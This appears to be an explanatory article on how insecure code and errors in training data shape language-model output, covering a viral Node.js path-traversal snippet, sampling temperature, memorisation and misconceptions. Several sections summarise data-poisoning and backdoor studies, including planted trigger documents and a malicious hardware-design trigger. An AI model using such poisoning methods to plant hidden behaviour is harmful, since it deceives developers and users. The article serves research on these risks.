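The people who tested the code probably missed the flaw because web browsers simplify an address before sending it, as does curl, a common command-line tool for making web requests. Both turn `/../../etc/passwd` into `/etc/passwd`, so the server looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd`, finds nothing and appears to be secure. Attackers can send the original address, and testers can do the same in curl by adding the option `--path-as-is`, which turns off the simplification.

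The snippet appeared in a community-written document on Mozilla's developer site in 2015 and stayed there until somebody fixed it in 2022. It also appeared on Stack Overflow in late 2015, and again in 2016 under another question, where a reader suspected the flaw but could not confirm it. One of the Stack Overflow pages has had over 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses also taught the code.

To find out how many projects had the flaw, Akhoundali and colleagues built an automated pipeline:

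1. It searched GitHub for files that contained a set of keywords from the snippet, which gave 41,870 files in 40,546 projects.
2. The analyser Semgrep flagged 8,397 of these files as possibly vulnerable.
3. The pipeline tried to start each flagged program in an isolated environment, and succeeded with 4,489.
4. It planted a file outside each server's folder and tried to read it through a web request. This worked for 1,756.

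Because the last step is a successful attack, the 1,756 include essentially no false alarms. The true number is likely higher. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, and the pipeline could only partly work around this limit. The pipeline also failed to run some programs, and when the researchers manually started the 30 most popular of these, nine were vulnerable. The count excludes forks too, and the most popular affected project had more than 5,200 of them. The researchers reported the flaw to 464 projects, and 63 fixed it.

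The study is less conclusive about copying because the researchers searched for a pattern of code, which some of the 1,756 programmers may have written without seeing the gist or anything derived from it. Joining the requested path to the folder's name is the obvious way to write a file server. The number of new vulnerable files grew until 2017, around when the snippet was spreading, and grew again from 2019, when a popular free course came out. The researchers consider the course a possible cause but say this needs more evidence.

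### Did chatbots learn the snippet?

Akhoundali and colleagues then asked chatbots to write a file server for Node.js without third-party libraries. They collected ten answers from each chatbot, 80 in all, and attacked each server. When the request didn't mention security, 76 of the 80 servers were vulnerable. After the researchers asked the chatbots to make their code secure, 42 of the 80 revised servers were still vulnerable. In separate conversations that asked for a secure server from the start, 56 servers were vulnerable.

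GPT-3.5 and one setting of Microsoft's Copilot never produced a secure server under any of the three conditions. The other chatbots usually did not write one unprompted, but asking for security helped. It generally helped more as a follow-up than at the start, perhaps because the chatbot could then look for specific problems in existing code.

The researchers conclude that the chatbots learned the vulnerable pattern from public code. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how much the snippet's frequency mattered without data on how often public code does the same task safely. The pipeline's second step left 33,436 files that Semgrep did not flag, but these only matched the keywords, and many may not be file servers. If 95% of comparable file servers in the training data were vulnerable, 76 out of 80 would be what frequency matching predicts. If the share were 60%, the flaw would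 be more common in the chatbots' code than in their training data, and if it were 99%, it would be slightly less common.

The wording of the request also matters. Programmers often use a library to serve files, which handles such paths safely, but the request ruled out libraries. The similar contexts in the training data are therefore programs that serve files without one, where the vulnerable pattern is probably more common than in Node.js code as a whole.

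The researchers also had no access to the chatbots' training data, or to a model trained without the snippet for comparison. They tested whether the generated code could be attacked, but not how closely it resembled the gist. Matching variable names or error messages would have suggested copying, whereas a model could produce the flaw alone by writing the obvious solution to a request that did not mention attackers. Even if the chatbots learned the flaw from public code, the researchers could not tell whether the GitHub projects or the tutorials and Stack Overflow posts contributed more.

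Finally, the 95% figure describes GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries, which are several generations old. A current assistant might do much better on the same request because of different training data or better training afterwards.

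## From share of the data to share of the output

In the simplest case, the secure and insecure versions of some code differ in a single token, as in `find_user`, and a model has learned the conditional prevalence *p* of the insecure version exactly. Temperature 1 leaves the flaw's share at *p*. At any other temperature *T*, the sampling software divides the logarithm of each option's probability by *T*, which is the same as raising the probability to the power 1/*T*, and then rescales the results to sum to one. The flaw's share of the output is then

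$$q = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

The effect is easier to follow in odds, the number of insecure answers for each secure one, because the software simply raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. If 60% of the relevant code is insecure, the odds are 1.5. At temperature 0.2 they become 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, so the flaw appears in 88% of answers. The logarithm of the odds is the logit, and on that scale the relationship is a straight line:

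$$\operatorname{logit} q = \frac{1}{T}\,\operatorname{logit} p.$$

| Temperature | Output share if 60% of the data is insecure | Output share if 30% is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Low temperatures therefore amplify a flaw found in most of the data and suppress one found in only a minority of it. *Transcendence* (2024) uses the same effect, a kind of majority vote, to explain how a model can outperform the experts it learned from.

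Equal changes in the data can also have very different effects on the output. Under greedy decoding, lowering the prevalence of a flaw from 80% to 60% has no effect, while lowering it from 60% to 40% removes the flaw from the output.

An overall flaw rate can hide these changes. If a test contains equal numbers of requests that test for each of the two flaws in the table, 45% of the answers are insecure at both temperature 1 and temperature 0.2, even though the lower temperature raises one flaw's rate by 28 percentage points and reduces the other's by 29.

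### Choices that take several tokens

Few real choices depend on a single token. Python programmers can paste a name into SQL text with the `%` operator, as `find_user` does, or with an f-string, which has an `f` before the opening quote mark and replaces names in braces with their values. Suppose that 30% of lookups use `%`, 30% use an f-string and 40% use a placeholder. The first two methods are insecure, so 60% of lookups have the flaw, and the formula predicts it in 88% of answers at temperature 0.2 and in all of them under greedy decoding.

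But the model picks one token at a time, and its first choice is whether to write the `f`. Only 30% of the code has one, so greedy decoding leaves it out. In the remaining code, placeholders outnumber `%` by 40 to 30, so greedy decoding picks the placeholder and never produces the flaw. At temperature 0.2, the flaw appears in about 20% of answers. The opposite can happen when programmers write the flaw one way and the secure version several ways. If 40% of the code has the flaw and two secure versions make up 30% each, greedy decoding always produces the flaw.

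At temperature 1 these complications disappear, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole answer. In the example, the placeholder has a probability of 70% × 4/7, or 40%, as in the data. Temperature 1 is therefore the best setting for testing whether a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

It also matters whether a model that predicts tokens accurately produces whole approaches in the right proportions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies this for question answering, treating differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. Its theory predicts that a model with only ordinary pretraining will be calibrated over meanings if it can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. That condition may hold for a short database lookup. The theory makes no such prediction for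 models trained with reinforcement learning, and it predicts that calibration can fail when a model reasons at length before answering, as current coding assistants often do.

Longer programs add another problem, because a model's choices become more random than they should be as it generates more text, and quality falls. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found that this error accumulates about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones. The usual fix is to stop the sampler from choosing unlikely tokens. If it keeps only the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability, an insecure option with a 5% share can disappear from the output even at temperature 1.

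### Imperfect learning and later training

The formula assumes that the model has learned *p* exactly, but the theory behind frequency matching doesn't guarantee this. Kalai and colleagues note that their calibration result concerns a single probability threshold, so it is weaker than the usual measures of calibration. A model could satisfy it and still overestimate how common one flaw is while underestimating another.

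A model may also have learned the share for a narrower context than the one an auditor counted. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with "may", which usually expresses possibility (about 83% of uses), and "must", which usually expresses obligation (84%). When sentences gave few clues to the intended meaning, most models did better on the more common meaning of each word. One family of models, Pythia, scored 99% and 98% on the common meanings but only 27% and 19% on the rare ones. When sentences did contain clues, the models used them and the link with frequency disappeared. The 83% and 84% figures come from general collections of English, because the researchers did not count the meanings in the models' own training data. The result still supports using conditional prevalence, since overall frequency predicted behaviour only when the context gave few clues.

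*The One-Word Census* (2026) looks at first like strong evidence against frequency matching. It collected one-word answers from 105 models in 95 categories. If models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency in text, the most popular answer in a category would have made up 12% of answers on average, but it made up 63%. More common words did tend to be chosen more often within a category, though the average correlation was only 0.30.

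However, a word's overall frequency is like a flaw's share of a whole corpus. How often "serendipity" appears in text is a weak guide to how often people name it when asked for a word. The census therefore shows that overall frequency predicts the models' answers poorly, but it doesn't show whether those answers match the ones people give.

Later training probably also explains part of the concentration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning both make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves.

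### Slope and offset

To test frequency matching properly, researchers would need the conditional prevalence of many insecure idioms in a model's training data, and the share of the model's answers that use each idiom when someone requests the task. They could then plot one point per idiom, with both shares converted to logits, and fit a straight line:

$$\operatorname{logit} q = a + b\,\operatorname{logit} p.$$

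If the model matches frequencies and the choices are simple, the slope *b* is 1/*T* and the offset *a* is zero. A slope of zero would mean that prevalence in the data doesn't help predict which flaws the model writes. The offset reflects anything that changes the odds of every flaw by the same factor. For instance, if later training cut the odds of every flaw to a third, flaws with prevalences of 60% and 30% would appear in 33% and 12.5% of answers at temperature 1. The slope would still be 1 and the offset would be −1.1. Researchers who measured only the total number of flaws would find far fewer than in the data and might conclude that prevalence doesn't matter, even though prevalence would still predict exactly which flaws are most common.

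Random errors in measuring prevalence flatten the slope, so a noisy static analyser could make the link look weaker than it is. Measuring rare flaws also takes many samples. If a flaw does not appear in 100 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the sample puts almost no lower limit on its logit.

Improta and colleagues came close to such a comparison, using broad categories of problems. They fine-tuned a code model with 1.3 billion parameters on the 4.4 million Python functions in their audit, then gave it the original descriptions of another 551,641 functions from the same source and had it write the code. The training functions and the model's functions covered the same mix of tasks, so the overall rates of flagged code are roughly comparable. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the model's functions and 4.98% of the training functions.

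The close match hides large differences between categories. Problems that make code harder to maintain rose from 20% of all problems in the training data to 65% in the output, mostly because the model often left out the parentheses that make Python call a function, or wrote `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing, mistakes that programmers seldom make. Violations of good practice fell from 53% to 25%, and security problems from 20% to 7%. Based on the paper's totals, maintenance problems were roughly six times as common per function in the output as in the training data, while security problems were somewhat rarer. The model had also learned from an earlier corpus of 2 trillion tokens, which the researchers could not inspect, so the 4.4 million functions were only part of the data that influenced its output.

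### Verbatim copies

A model can also reproduce a flawed snippet word for word. Repetition in the training data makes this more likely, but not in the same way that it affects the choice between idioms. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data, the Pile, and counted the passage as memorised if greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The models had up to 6 billion parameters.

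Among passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times, the memorised share rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same amount. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The largest model completed 33% of passages from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts. These figures come from a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, so they don't apply to the Pile as a whole. To check that the models weren't completing passages simply because the text was predictable, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile.

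Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models write freely and searched the output for passages from the training data. The models wrote a passage with ten copies in the data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy, whereas a calibrated model would write it ten times as often. Even so, repeated passages were rarer in the output than in the data, because passages with few copies hardly ever appeared.

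Compounding across tokens helps explain a growth rate this steep. The researchers mostly studied passages of 100 characters, or roughly 40 tokens, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If extra copies raise each token's probability by 19%, the whole passage becomes about 1,000 times as likely. The choice between a quote mark and a question mark in `find_user` doesn't compound this way, so the steep curve for copying is weak evidence of how often a model will choose an insecure idiom.

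Natural duplicates can be misleading evidence of how repetition affects memorisation, since simple text may be both easier to memorise and more likely to be copied. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions into a training corpus and choosing at random how often each appeared, up to 256 times. Memorisation again increased with repetition, and a model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorise the text than one with 1 billion. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found the same advantage for larger models when the training data was random sequences, which have no patterns to help a model guess.

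Timing also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained on them throughout. Two flawed snippets with the same number of copies could therefore have different effects if one appeared mainly late in training.

Insecure idioms usually reach a model as many different pieces of code rather than exact copies. Wei and colleagues have some evidence on how this kind of variation affects learning. They trained models on reworded versions of the biographies, and the models could still supply personal details. With many repetitions, the larger model did better when given only a name than a model trained on exact copies. But a model trained on paraphrases of a test question still failed to answer the original. Varied examples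 can therefore teach something more flexible than exact copies do, but not for every kind of material.

### Count or share?

A flaw that appears in 250 files may have the same effect however many other files the corpus contains. The best-known evidence for this is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, 250 planted documents made models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a particular rare phrase, but 100 did not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted share of tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but the effect was about as strong.

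Wei and colleagues found, by contrast, that the share mattered for their inserted texts. They trained models of the same size on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same number of copies of the texts in each corpus. The models trained on the larger corpus memorised less.

The results differ partly because the two experiments changed different things. Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size along with corpus size, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results. The learning tasks also differed. All 250 planted documents taught one simple rule, whereas each text in Hubble had to be memorised separately.

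Neither result carries over directly to an insecure idiom. The rare phrase did not occur in ordinary text, so gibberish followed it in 100% of cases however large the corpus was, and the model needed only enough examples to learn the rule. Joined queries, by contrast, appear alongside many secure ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 queries, 6,000 of them joined, adding 250 more joined queries raises the insecure share from 60% to 61%. Making the corpus ten times larger with similar code leaves the share unchanged, because it adds flawed and secure queries in the same proportion.

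An obscure task falls between these cases. If a corpus has only 20 programs that use a little-known library, all of them secure, then adding 250 copies of one flawed tutorial would raise the insecure share from zero to 93%. A few hundred copies could therefore determine what a model writes for rare tasks while having almost no effect on common ones.

Other experiments suggest that neither the number of planted examples nor their share of the data is enough by itself to predict what a model learns. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted habit was to answer Michael, but nobody else, in German. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, did not learn it from 15,000 planted examples alone. After training on a mixture of 2,500 planted and 97,500 ordinary examples, it showed the habit 92% of the time, though this result comes from a single run. When there were few planted examples, adding too much ordinary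 data weakened the habit again.

How much repeated text harms a model's general ability also depends on more than its share of the training data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied only how often each one appeared. An intermediate number of repeats did the most harm, and in the worst case for the largest model, it wasted about a third of the computing power. An audit of a corpus should therefore report a flaw's count, its conditional prevalence and how many of the examples are copies.

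### Experiments that change the flawed share

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, varied the amount of flawed code directly. They trained three small models on just under 700 short pieces of Python, each paired with a description, after replacing 5 to 40 secure pieces (0.7% to 5.8% of the training set) with insecure versions of the same code. They then gave the models descriptions of similar tasks and checked the answers by hand.

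Without flawed training examples, the models wrote no insecure answers. In the two pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, the insecure share rose by about 5 percentage points for every five flawed examples, and peaked at 81%. The paper describes that peak as more than thirteen times the flawed share of the training data.

Most of the apparent amplification comes from using the whole training set as the denominator. The researchers divided the flaws into three groups and added flaws from only one group at a time. The groups had 109, 73 and 73 examples. The team appears to have set aside about 33 from each for testing, which leaves roughly 75, 40 and 40 for training. So at the top rate, nearly all the relevant examples were insecure in the two smaller groups, and a little over half were insecure in the largest. The table gives the same estimate for 20 flawed examples, or 2.9% of the training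 set. The third model, Seq2Seq, had no pretraining.

| Kind of flaw | Estimated conditional prevalence | CodeT5+ | CodeBERT | Seq2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe handling of input | 27% | 41% | 12% | 9% |
| Insecure configuration | 50% | 36% | 27% | 9% |
| Weak protection of data | 50% | 33% | 33% | 6% |

Eight of the nine rates are below the estimated prevalence, so on this measure the models mostly reproduced flaws less often than frequency matching predicts. The prevalence estimates are rough because the training set may contain other code for similar tasks. Each rate comes from only about 33 answers, so it is uncertain by up to 17 percentage points either way. The models gave one answer per description, chosen by searching for likely sequences, so the rates are not shares of samples drawn at temperature 1.

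The models' ability also affects the comparison. Seq2Seq wrote the least accurate code, and nonsensical answers do not count as insecure. Across all experiments, the models and settings that produced more accurate code also tended to produce more flaws (a correlation of 0.44). The choice of model explained 35% of the variation in insecure answers, almost as much as the number of flawed examples (37%).

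Flaws from real projects had less consistent effects in an experiment by Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (*Poison with Style*, 2026). They scanned 6 million files from The Stack with CodeQL and fine-tuned a model to write the vulnerable functions they found. To test the model, they removed a random function from each of 1,000 files and had the model fill it in, before and after fine-tuning.

The share of insecure results rose from 3.4% to 38.2% for poor input checking and from 3.5% to 14.2% for path traversal, but only from 0.5% to 2.3% for cross-site scripting, which lets attackers run their own code in a web page. There were too few files to test the injection of system commands. Tran and colleagues also report that SQL injection hardly increased, but they give no figure for it after fine-tuning. They conclude that public vulnerable code is too scarce and too varied in function for a model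 to learn some flaws from it efficiently.

The contrast between flaws is smaller in odds than in percentages. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of path traversal by 4.6 and those of cross-site scripting by 4.7, so the two flaws increased by almost the same amount in logits. They differed mainly in their starting rates. The odds of poor input checking rose about 18-fold, possibly because that flaw had more training examples or fits into more kinds of function.

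The test also used random functions, and most of them probably gave the model no chance to write a given flaw. If only 3% of the removed functions put a user's text into a web page, a rate of 2.3% would mean the model wrote the flaw in most of those. Every function the model learned to write during fine-tuning was vulnerable, so a fair comparison would use the insecure share of only the test functions where the same flaw was possible.

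## Errors that many authors share and errors that differ

Two kinds of error can be equally common in the training data and still appear at very different rates in a model's output. Suppose 30% of the examples of a task are right and 70% are wrong. If the wrong examples all contain the same error, greedy decoding always produces that error. If they instead contain ten different errors, each in 7% of the examples, the right version is the most common, so greedy decoding always produces it.

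| Temperature | Wrong answers if there is one error | Wrong answers if there are ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

If an error has *n* equally common forms, the temperature formula gains a term:

$$\operatorname{logit} q = \frac{1}{T}\,\operatorname{logit} p \;-\; \left(\frac{1}{T}-1\right)\log n.$$

The new term is zero at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it is −9.2 for an error with ten forms, which is enough to turn a large majority of wrong answers into a tiny minority. So if researchers plotted output against prevalence at a low temperature, errors with many forms would fall far below the line for errors with only one form, even if the model had learned every frequency exactly.

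This assumes that the right version and the ten errors all begin with different tokens. If the errors share their first token, greedy decoding picks that token and ends up writing one of the errors.

### Voting among imperfect experts

Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote among the people who produced the training data. *Transcendence* trained small models on records of chess games between players rated below a set limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models played at a level of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Weak players make many blunders, but if they blunder in different ways, a good move can still be the most common one in a position. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

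The researchers also proved that, under simplified conditions, a model sampled at temperature 1 can't beat the best of the experts it learned from, because its output is an average of theirs. A third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them at any temperature. The researchers suspect that these players' moves were too similar for voting to help much, and they found less variety in that model's training data.

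Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested voting more directly by training a small model, GPT-2, on invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but its accuracy was close to 20% at temperature 1.

People often share misconceptions, and when they do, a vote among them can fail. A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. That condition may hold for encryption libraries, but probably not for database lookups, which all sorts of programmers write.

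An older experiment on image recognition shows that a network can learn the right answer even when it is only slightly more common than each wrong one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11% of the labels were then right, but their best network still recognised 91% of digits. In another test, they used 20 noisy labels for each clean one and made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. These networks output the most likely label, so the result is comparable to greedy decoding.

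The networks needed more correct examples as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten noisy ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. If the training data contains few examples of the right answer, a model may therefore get it wrong even when that answer is the most common one.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

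In the voting argument, the model learns the frequencies exactly, and the sampling software then favours right answers over scattered errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether the learned probabilities also favour right answers over scattered errors.

Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training data, the errors were random, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

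To score a model, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average for the random errors, and calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50%. The usual test can mislead because it compares the right answer with only one wrong answer. If a model gives errors a total probability of 50%, split evenly among ten possible errors, each error gets 5%. The right answer then easily beats any one of them, even though the model is as likely to write an error as the right answer.

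The 86-million-parameter model modestly favoured right answers over random errors, assigning the right answers 59.0% of the probability. It did not favour them over errors that followed a consistent false rule, where the figure was 48.8%. That figure is slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, it was 49.3%.

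Krestnikov then increased the number of random errors per problem, again with 86 million parameters.

| Random errors per problem | Right answer's share under frequency matching | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first average is lower than 59.0% because these averages come from two training runs and a broader set of problems. The gap between the last two columns grows from 6 to 16 percentage points, but only from 7 to 11 on problems where all the solutions had the same length. Krestnikov concludes only that the preference does not shrink as errors are added.

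With four errors per problem, wrong answers still have 64% of the probability, so sampling at temperature 1 would usually produce one. But several errors share that 64%, so the right answer may often be the most likely single answer.

Krestnikov also tested greedy decoding on models trained with one wrong solution for each right one. The largest models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on a consistent rule. Some failures reflect a lack of ability, since no model got multi-step arithmetic right. The smallest models also showed a gap (31% against 21%), although the probabilities they assigned did not favor right answers. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can produce such a gap just because random errors spread probability over many wrong answers.

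### When the consistent error is in the majority

In a further test, Krestnikov made the consistent error more common than the right answer. When the error made up 60% of the data, the smallest model gave the wrong solution a higher probability than the right one on 72% of problems. When it made up 80%, the model did so on 90% of problems. These percentages include every problem on which the wrong solution was more likely, by any margin, so they don't show that the model would write the error more often than it appeared in the data. A model that gave the wrong solution a probability of 60% on every problem would score 100% on this measure, but would write that solution in only 60% of answers at temperature 1.

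The percentages show that the model usually favoured a consistent error once it was more common than the right answer. They don't predict what the model would write under greedy decoding, because the test averages over the tokens of two complete solutions, while greedy decoding picks one token at a time.

### Errors that vary predictably

Errors can vary a lot across a corpus and still be predictable in each case. Krestnikov tested this by training larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on wrong multiplications. Each error added one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which amount. The right answer's share was 43% to 45% with these errors, 54% to 57% with random errors, and about 50% with a single false rule.

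Models therefore seem to favour the right answer only over errors they cannot predict. The shares below 50% are harder to explain, because the models may have learned the false pattern or may just have been less sure of the arithmetic. The right answer also remained more likely than the specific error that fit the pattern, by about 65% to 35% in one model.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of Krestnikov's paper claimed that models reject a false system more strongly the more complicated it is, because complicated errors are harder to compress. The current version withdraws this claim and two others. The evidence for it was that models preferred the right answer in 47% of pairs when there was one false rule, but in 79% when there were two. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the wrong answers, the right answer's share hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%), so the apparent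 preference came from splitting the errors' probability between two wrong answers. A second experiment, with false rules that stored between 1 and 64 constants, also showed that rejection did not increase with complexity.

One of the other two withdrawn claims was that models prefer consistent errors to right answers, but this result was an effect of length. The other was that models of every size prefer right answers to random errors. In the main experiment, only the 86-million-parameter model did. With a second set of training data, the preference appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more. Small models are hard to judge on this measure because they assign a lot of probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training.

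Models can favour the truth over a consistent error. For one such error, the right answer had a 55.6% share in the largest model. That error changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. Krestnikov has no full explanation for why the result differed from those for other consistent errors.

All of these models are far smaller than current assistants, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Most of the evidence comes from computer-generated mathematics, but Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the replacement was consistent, such as "Japan" for every "France", the models showed no preference for the original text. Random replacements could take too many forms to measure properly.

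### Common misconceptions

The best-known example of models repeating a shared human error comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

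On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. But larger models did better than smaller ones when the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia. This suggests that larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly from human text.

The researchers had discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the 58% figure doesn't measure how often models repeat misconceptions in general. The researchers also didn't count how often each misconception appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

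### Slips and shared flaws in code

None of these experiments tested insecure code, so applying their results to it is an inference. Typing slips probably differ from one programmer to the next, because a programmer can misspell any name or reverse any comparison. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) supports this with data from ten Java projects. Buggy code tended to be less predictable to a statistical language model than other code, and it became more predictable once programmers fixed it. If most bugs were habits that many programmers shared, they should have been easy to predict.

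Missing overflow checks in C and queries built by joining strings resemble popular misconceptions. The code works in ordinary use, so many programmers can independently write the same flaw without noticing.

A programming contest provides some evidence that security flaws often come from misunderstandings. Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, examined 94 projects in which separate teams wrote programs to one of three specifications. They found that 78% of the projects contained a flaw that came from misunderstanding a security concept, while 21% contained a simple slip in an otherwise valid security measure. In 45%, the team had not attempted some less obvious requirement. For example, several teams encrypted their data but did nothing to stop an attacker from altering it.

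These figures count projects with at least one flaw of each kind, so they don't show exactly how similar the flaws were. About three quarters of the teams had also taken the same series of online courses, which may have left them with similar gaps in knowledge. All the teams knew that other teams would attack their programs, whereas many programmers give security little thought.

A missing check may be especially likely to be the most common version of a piece of code, because there is one obvious way to leave the check out and often several ways to include it. For example, a programmer can stop a file server from letting visitors read files outside its folder by refusing addresses that contain "..", by checking where the finished path leads, or by serving only files from a fixed list. If 40% of servers have no check, each of these methods appears in 20%, and the four versions begin with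 different tokens, greedy decoding will leave the check out.

Joined queries are harder to classify because programmers in different languages join strings in different ways, and Python alone has several. This variety may do little to keep a model from reproducing the flaw. The surrounding code shows the language and often which method the author prefers, so the model can usually predict the form the flaw will take. In that respect, joined queries resemble Krestnikov's predictable errors more than the random ones.

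Copying can also turn one person's mistake into a shared error. The popular C++ snippet that sometimes picks an invisible end marker contains a small counting mistake. In a vote among programs, this mistake would matter little if it appeared in only one, but each copy adds another vote for it.

If this reasoning is right, lowering the temperature should have opposite effects on the two kinds of error. Compared with the programmers they learned from, models should make fewer typing slips but write an insecure idiom more often wherever it is the most common way to do a task. To test this, an audit of the training data would need to record both the overall conditional prevalence of each flaw and how common its most frequent form is.

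## Do models err where public code errs?

If models learn insecure idioms from public code, their mistakes should resemble the mistakes in that code. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's output with a corpus, or with particular lines that programmers got wrong and later fixed. But a resemblance could have causes other than how often a mistake appears in the training data. Some code is hard to write, so people and models may both get it wrong. A model may also have memorised a flawed file, or the earlier lines of a file may make the mistake more likely.

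Among the 114 papers in their review, He and colleagues found ten that link vulnerable training code to insecure output. The review includes papers that only discuss such a link, so these are not ten tests of it. They fall into four groups:

- One is a corpus audit, the count of known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2 by Jahanshahi and Mockus.
- One compares a model's completions with code that programmers once got wrong. This is the Copilot study by Asare and colleagues, described below.
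- One is a training experiment, in which researchers planted malicious hardware designs in the training data along with a trigger. The trained model then wrote the malicious design when the trigger appeared.
- The other seven mainly look at what models or their users write. They are the Codex and Copilot evaluations by Chen and colleagues and by Pearce and colleagues, two studies of programmers working with an assistant, a security benchmark, a tool for scanning generated code and a study of hallucination in code.

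Only the training experiment changed the data, and it tested a deliberate attack rather than a flaw that programmers commonly write. Improta and colleagues came closer to isolating one property of ordinary data by training models on filtered and unfiltered code, but the review lists their study under incorrect code. The ten papers therefore fit the reviewers' broader complaint that few studies of code models isolate a single property of the data.

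The review also reports that Codex wrote comments with biases like those of GPT-3, the general language model it was built from, but the GitHub comments that researchers inspected did not show the same associations. A model that writes code has usually learned from ordinary text as well, so a code corpus may not contain the source of everything it writes.

### Obsolete function calls

Obsolete function calls allow a more direct comparison. Developers of a library (a package of ready-made code) often rename or replace its functions. The old version usually keeps working for a while, but the developers mark it as deprecated, meaning that new code should avoid it. A deprecated call is not usually a security flaw, but its conditional prevalence is easy to calculate because researchers can also count calls to the replacement.

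Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of old and new calls from eight Python libraries. In public repositories they found 9,022 functions that used an old call and 19,103 that used a new one, so 32% used an old call. They cut off each function just before the line with the call and had seven models, all from early 2024 or before, continue it using greedy decoding. Depending on the model, 77% to 91% of the completions used neither call, and 25% to 37% of the rest used the old one.

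Much of this agreement, which looks like frequency matching, comes from the design of the test. The 28,125 prompts came from the same functions used to calculate the 32% figure, and the models usually wrote whichever call the original programmer had used. They chose the old call in 70% to 90% of cases where the function had used it, but in only 9% to 18% of cases where the function had used the new one.

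The overall rate is an average of these two rates, weighted by how many completions fall in each group. For CodeGen-6b, one of the better models at finding the right function, 29.3% of the completions that used either call came from old-style functions, so the overall rate was

$$0.293 \times 90.0\% + 0.707 \times 11.1\% = 34.2\%.$$

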